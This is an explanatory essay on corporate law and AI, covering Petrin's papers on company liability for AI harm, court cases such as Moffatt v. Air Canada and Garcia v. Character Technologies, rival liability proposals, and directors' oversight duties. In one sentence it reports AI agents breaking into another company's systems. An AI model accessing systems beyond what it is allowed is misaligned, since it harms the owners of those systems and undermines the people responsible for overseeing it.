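In 2019 Petrin wrote that, according to AI experts, highly advanced machine intelligence could arrive in 20 to 30 years. He gave Western Law the same range in November 2020, which means roughly 2039 to 2050. His forecast was fairly ordinary for the time. In a survey that LoPucki cites, the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040, and Armour and Eidenmüller found estimates ranging from a decade to two centuries.

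By late 2026 the range looked slow, since many people in the field expected AI to match human experts within a few years. Matching experts would not necessarily make AI a good manager of a whole company, and the most relevant recent trials tested only parts of the job. Researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School gave the same business case to groups of people and to an AI "board". Evaluators rated the AI board much higher on the quality of its decisions, its use of evidence and its plans for implementation. The human groups lost focus and overlooked data.

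The AI board used software to simulate a discussion among several AI agents, so it resembled the fused board that Petrin had predicted. But nobody had to carry out its decisions or live with the results, and it lacked the human groups' ability to build trust. The researchers concluded that AI boards would not replace people but could already help them plan.

Stadler and Reeves, who had earlier tested ChatGPT on the transport company, later spent a year bringing AI into the meetings of a real executive team. In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, they found that the AI was valuable because it differed from the humans, which is a reason to keep both.

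The law could also keep companies from adopting a fused board long after the technology is ready. Petrin expects lawmakers eventually to drop the requirement that directors be human. Armour and Eidenmüller point out that this requirement could become a way to ensure that people still oversee companies that software could run alone.

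## Court decisions on harm caused by AI, and the duties of managers

By 2026 people were suing companies over harm from AI, and Petrin wrote two companion papers about these lawsuits. *When AI Hurts*, which the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* is due to publish in 2027, is about what companies owe to the people their AI injures. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026), a working paper from May 2026 that will become a book chapter, is about what the lawsuits mean for managers. He summarised both papers in *Corporate Accountability for AI* (Petrin), on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog.

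### Harm without a human wrong

Courts still usually hold a company liable by attributing a person's wrong to it. According to Petrin, this is the only basis for company liability in Canada and the United Kingdom apart from strict liability. Attribution fails if no person did anything wrong, which may happen more often as AI systems act more independently and become harder to understand.

Suppose a property company lets an AI agent control the heating in its flats. One team chose the system, another connected it to the boilers, and a third told it to cut costs. Each team took ordinary care. In January the agent turns off the heating in a flat that it wrongly treats as empty, and the elderly tenant ends up in hospital. She may be unable to name any employee who was careless. Under entity-level liability, a court would ask whether the company as a whole had taken reasonable care, for example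 by testing the agent with the boilers and the cost-cutting instruction before winter. Some American courts already combine what several employees knew, as Petrin proposed in 2013.

The difficulty is greater when a claim or criminal charge requires intent or knowledge. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tech Policy Press's *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* described a "crime in substance but not in law" and proposed a new corporate offence to cover such cases.

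### What the courts have decided

Petrin groups the cases by what the AI was doing: giving people information, creating a risk of injury, or making decisions.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. When he asked for the money, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2025 California law that bars a similar argument by stopping defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

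OpenAI won the other information case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist found out this was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the company warned users about mistakes and had worked to reduce them. Petrin concludes from the two cases that companies are responsible for what their AI tells people, but are not automatically liable for releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes.

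The cases about risk involve much worse harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, along with Google and its parent company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. Petrin writes that the court "found" that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk, but a court deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes, without requiring proof, that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related suits, so the court will not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. Ramakrishnan lists several similar suits against OpenAI.

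*Benavides v. Tesla* went to a jury over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, reached down for a phone he had dropped, and his car ran through a junction, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion. In August 2025 the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

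In the oldest case about decisions, *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a computer program's estimate of his risk of reoffending, and the program's method was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges could consider such scores if they knew the limitations and did not let the scores determine the sentence.

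In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's applicant-screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed over part of their hiring to it. The court applied this theory to Workday as a company, not to its software. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

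Petrin concludes that courts have found existing law broadly adequate, but the six cases only partly support this. Claimants won against Air Canada and Tesla, but lost against OpenAI and the state of Wisconsin. Garcia settled, and the rulings in Mobley's case only let him continue. All six cases are from the United States or Canada, and the Air Canada decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it does not bind other courts even in that province.

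The six cases are fairly good evidence that North American courts won't let a company blame its software. They are much weaker evidence about autonomous AI, because in each one the claimant could point to something people had chosen to do, such as putting a chatbot on a website or selling a driver-assistance system. None resembles the tenant's case, where many people made small decisions and nobody was clearly at fault.

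### Who should answer for the harm

Treating the AI as the company's legal agent could help the tenant, because a court could then attribute the AI's acts to the company, as it does with an employee's. Petrin sees only a narrow case for this, because someone can usually trace the harm to a company's poor design, testing, warnings or supervision. He identifies two possible gaps. In one, everybody took reasonable care and the AI still caused harm nobody could have foreseen. In the other, the law requires intent or knowledge that no person or company had, and the victim cannot sue for negligence either. Even then, a court would have to decide what counts as a wrong by a program and whether the program was acting within its assigned tasks.

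He is more firmly against making AI a legal person. Lawmakers could do it, but they would have to define the AI's rights, its standard of care and its state of mind, and find a way to punish it. Companies might use the AI's legal status to avoid liability. Victims would gain little, since courts can already reach assets that an AI controls.

Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, wants personhood for AI for a different reason. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2025) argued that once AI has self-awareness, agency and general intelligence, firms would create more value with an AI as their manager than as their property. But he would exclude AI managers from corporations and from other very large firms, suggesting thresholds such as $10 billion in assets and 5,000 employees. Firms with AI managers would have to register with the federal government, and their human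 owners or managers would need the power to remove the AI by majority vote.

Rhee accepts that an AI with no assets is "a dead end of liability", so he would require firms to pay for insurance and a liability fund. That largely answers Petrin's worry about a shield. But it does not show that victims need AI to be a legal person, since lawmakers could require the same fund from any company that uses AI to manage its business. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee, 2026), he added that an AI manager is "a nonstarter" if it cannot fulfil a manager's duties. He suggested that owners should impose those duties by contract and monitor the AI closely.

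The disagreement over strict liability matters more to victims. Petrin rejects strict liability as a general rule but would consider it for particular uses, because the danger depends on how a company uses AI. A program that sorts email is much less dangerous than one that drives a lorry. In their 2019 book, he and Choudhury had already doubted that strict liability for companies would be as fair and efficient as its supporters hope.

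By contrast, Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, leans towards making companies strictly liable at first when their AI harms people (*Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, 2025). Later, a company might have a defence if it could prove with reliable evidence that its system was safe, and safer than human decisions alone. He thinks it unreasonable to expect someone injured by a driverless car to prove that the AI acted carelessly. If the company that used the AI can't pay, he would make its parent companies liable, and if necessary the individual investors behind them. This would also deal with the self-driving subsidiaries that worried Armour and Eidenmüller.

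Under Strine's initial rule, the tenant would only have to show that the AI had turned off her heating and made her ill. Under Petrin's, she would also have to show that the company's testing or controls were inadequate, and the company holds most of the evidence. His approach helps when fault is spread across a company, but if the company's precautions were reasonable, she would get nothing. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes no-fault liability for physical injuries only. This would cover her and is closer to the limited strict liability that Petrin might accept.

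Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, agrees with Petrin that negligence should be the main basis for liability, at least for the developers of the most capable models. He would make negligence easier to prove. A clear malfunction, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide, would be enough on its own for a case to reach a jury. But he finds larger gaps in negligence law than Petrin does. It seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent may have no claim against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty of care to such cases.

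Ramakrishnan also argues that no liability rule is enough for the most powerful AI. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion releases a model that causes $100 billion of damage. It can pay at most $20 billion, so liability for the other $80 billion gives it no reason to be more careful. If it expects to lose in court, it may even take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Liability can also discourage developers from investigating dangers, because whatever they find may become evidence against them. He therefore wants laws that make developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work.

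Petrin's entity-level liability has the same limits, since it also makes companies pay after the harm occurs. He accepts a role for new regulation, but his two papers are mainly about what courts can do with existing law.

### From the company's liability to its managers

When a company pays damages, its shareholders lose money and may think that better managers would have prevented the loss. They can sue the managers on the company's behalf in a derivative claim. Courts have said very little about what managers' fiduciary duties require of them in relation to AI. Petrin suggests working from what he calls the "outside in", by looking at the lawsuits that outsiders bring against companies, which already indicate what can go wrong and what precautions courts expect.

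An airline's board knows from *Moffatt* that the company will have to answer for its chatbot's mistakes, and from *Walters* that clear warnings may help. After *Garcia* and *Benavides*, managers should consider possible physical and mental harm before releasing an AI product. Petrin also wants every board to adopt a policy on how the company uses AI.

Managers also use AI in their own work. If most companies come to use an AI tool that clearly produces better results, a board that ignores it may breach its duty of care by failing to inform itself properly. Petrin thinks this could happen first in risk management and compliance, where AI is already common.

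The more familiar danger is that managers rely too much on AI. They may not know how a system works, whether it had complete information, or which alternatives it evaluated. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on certain experts, but Petrin says AI does not count as one. He still borrows from the rules on experts, saying that managers should choose the system carefully, use it only for questions it can handle, and check its answers against what they already know.

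He also draws on the cases about decisions, but less convincingly. *Loomis* suggests that a human must have the final say, while he reads *Mobley* as possibly allowing a company to delegate even core decisions if the outcomes are lawful. The comparison with *Loomis* is weak because Loomis was facing prison, whereas shareholders choose to risk their money. The court in *Mobley* considered who could be liable under discrimination law and did not rule on how much a board may delegate. Petrin warns that its reasoning may not apply elsewhere.

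### *ASIC v Bekier*

The most direct judicial comments on directors and AI come from an Australian case about a casino. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, sued 11 directors and executives of The Star Entertainment Group. According to The Lawyer Mag's *ASIC faults Star Entertainment directors over junket and UnionPay failures*, the case was about Star's dealings with junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos, and with its main bank over the use of China UnionPay cards.

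Justice Michael Lee gave judgment in the Federal Court on 5 March 2026. Hanrahan explained in *ASIC and The Star* (2026) that Justice Lee held that Matt Bekier, the former chief executive, had breached his duty of care in four of the seven instances that ASIC alleged. ASIC also proved its three claims against Paula Martin, the former general counsel and company secretary. Two other executives had already admitted liability, and the claims against the former chairman and six other non-executive directors failed.

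The court later disqualified Bekier and Martin from managing companies and ordered both to pay penalties, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*. Martin's penalty was A$400,000, according to Neilson's *Star’s senior lawyer fails to explain away misconduct, court finds* (2026). Neilson's *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (2026) reports that she has appealed.

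None of the claims depended on anyone's use of AI, so Justice Lee's remarks about it were unnecessary for the decision. They do not bind later courts, though other judges may find them persuasive. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, call the case the first in Australia to discuss how boards use AI. Petrin thinks it may be the first decision to comment directly on the subject.

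Justice Lee saw nothing wrong in principle with directors using AI to work through the long sets of papers that management sends them before meetings. He thought it might help with information overload, which he did not accept as an excuse. He advised caution, however, about reading AI summaries instead of the papers. Technology could help directors understand the material, he said, but "cannot displace judgment". He wanted boards to adopt formal policies and not "just wink at informal 'shadow' use".

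The non-executive directors won because they had a right to rely on Bekier and Martin to bring serious risks to them. Some of the relevant information was in the board papers, but Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* notes that it was sometimes buried in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports. A director with a good AI tool could search those appendices in minutes. If such tools become normal, directors may find it harder to excuse missing a warning there, although they could still say that executives should have told them.

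### Warning signs and the oversight duty

Most American law on the oversight duty comes from Delaware. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, managers must set up controls over the company's conduct and respond to warning signs. Shareholders rarely win claims for breach of this duty, because they must show that managers "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them.

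*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders a better chance of succeeding when they sue directors for poor oversight. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and a shareholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Petrin thinks that AI could also be mission critical where it is central to a company's business, but notes that the courts have not yet tested this.

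In 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms that had harmed a user. John Coates, a professor of corporate law at Harvard, asked how the boards of Meta and Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, would respond, since directors cannot ignore red flags. Petrin goes further and argues that successful lawsuits over AI should put managers on notice of similar harms.

Suppose a company earns most of its money from a companion chatbot for teenagers. A jury orders a competitor to pay $30 million to the family of a boy after its chatbot encouraged him to harm himself. The competitor's chatbot had no age check and alerted nobody when the boy talked about suicide. The company's general counsel sends the board a two-page summary of the case and points out that the company's own chatbot has the same two faults.

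If the directors order a safety review, set a deadline for fixing both faults and make sure staff meet it, they have probably met their oversight duty, even if the new alert later fails and the company has to pay another family. If they read the summary and do nothing, and the company loses a similar $30 million case a year later, shareholders could try to recover the money from the directors. The summary would be the best evidence that the directors knew of the danger. If they never saw the summary because nobody reports to the board on safety, the shareholders would rely on *Marchand*.

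A board that ordered a review but handled it poorly would probably not be liable for failed oversight, because it had not consciously ignored the problem. Directors answer to shareholders for poor oversight only if they acted in something close to bad faith, even though the company itself can be liable to outsiders for ordinary carelessness. Managers can therefore learn from lawsuits which dangers to look for without becoming much easier to sue.

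A competitor's defeat in court is also a weaker warning than the company's own. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that signs of trouble in the wider market were not red flags about wrongdoing at the bank. Directors could make the same argument about a lawsuit over another company's chatbot. In the example, the general counsel's note about the identical faults makes that hard to argue. Without the note, the directors would have a reasonable defence, especially if the competitor had settled and no court had found its product unsafe.

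In 2019, Petrin described three things that could happen to managerial liability once AI ran companies. He now expects a more gradual change while humans are still in charge. As AI improves, he thinks it may make less sense to insist on a human "decider", and courts would judge managers mainly on the systems and controls they set up around the AI. If so, oversight would become their most important duty.
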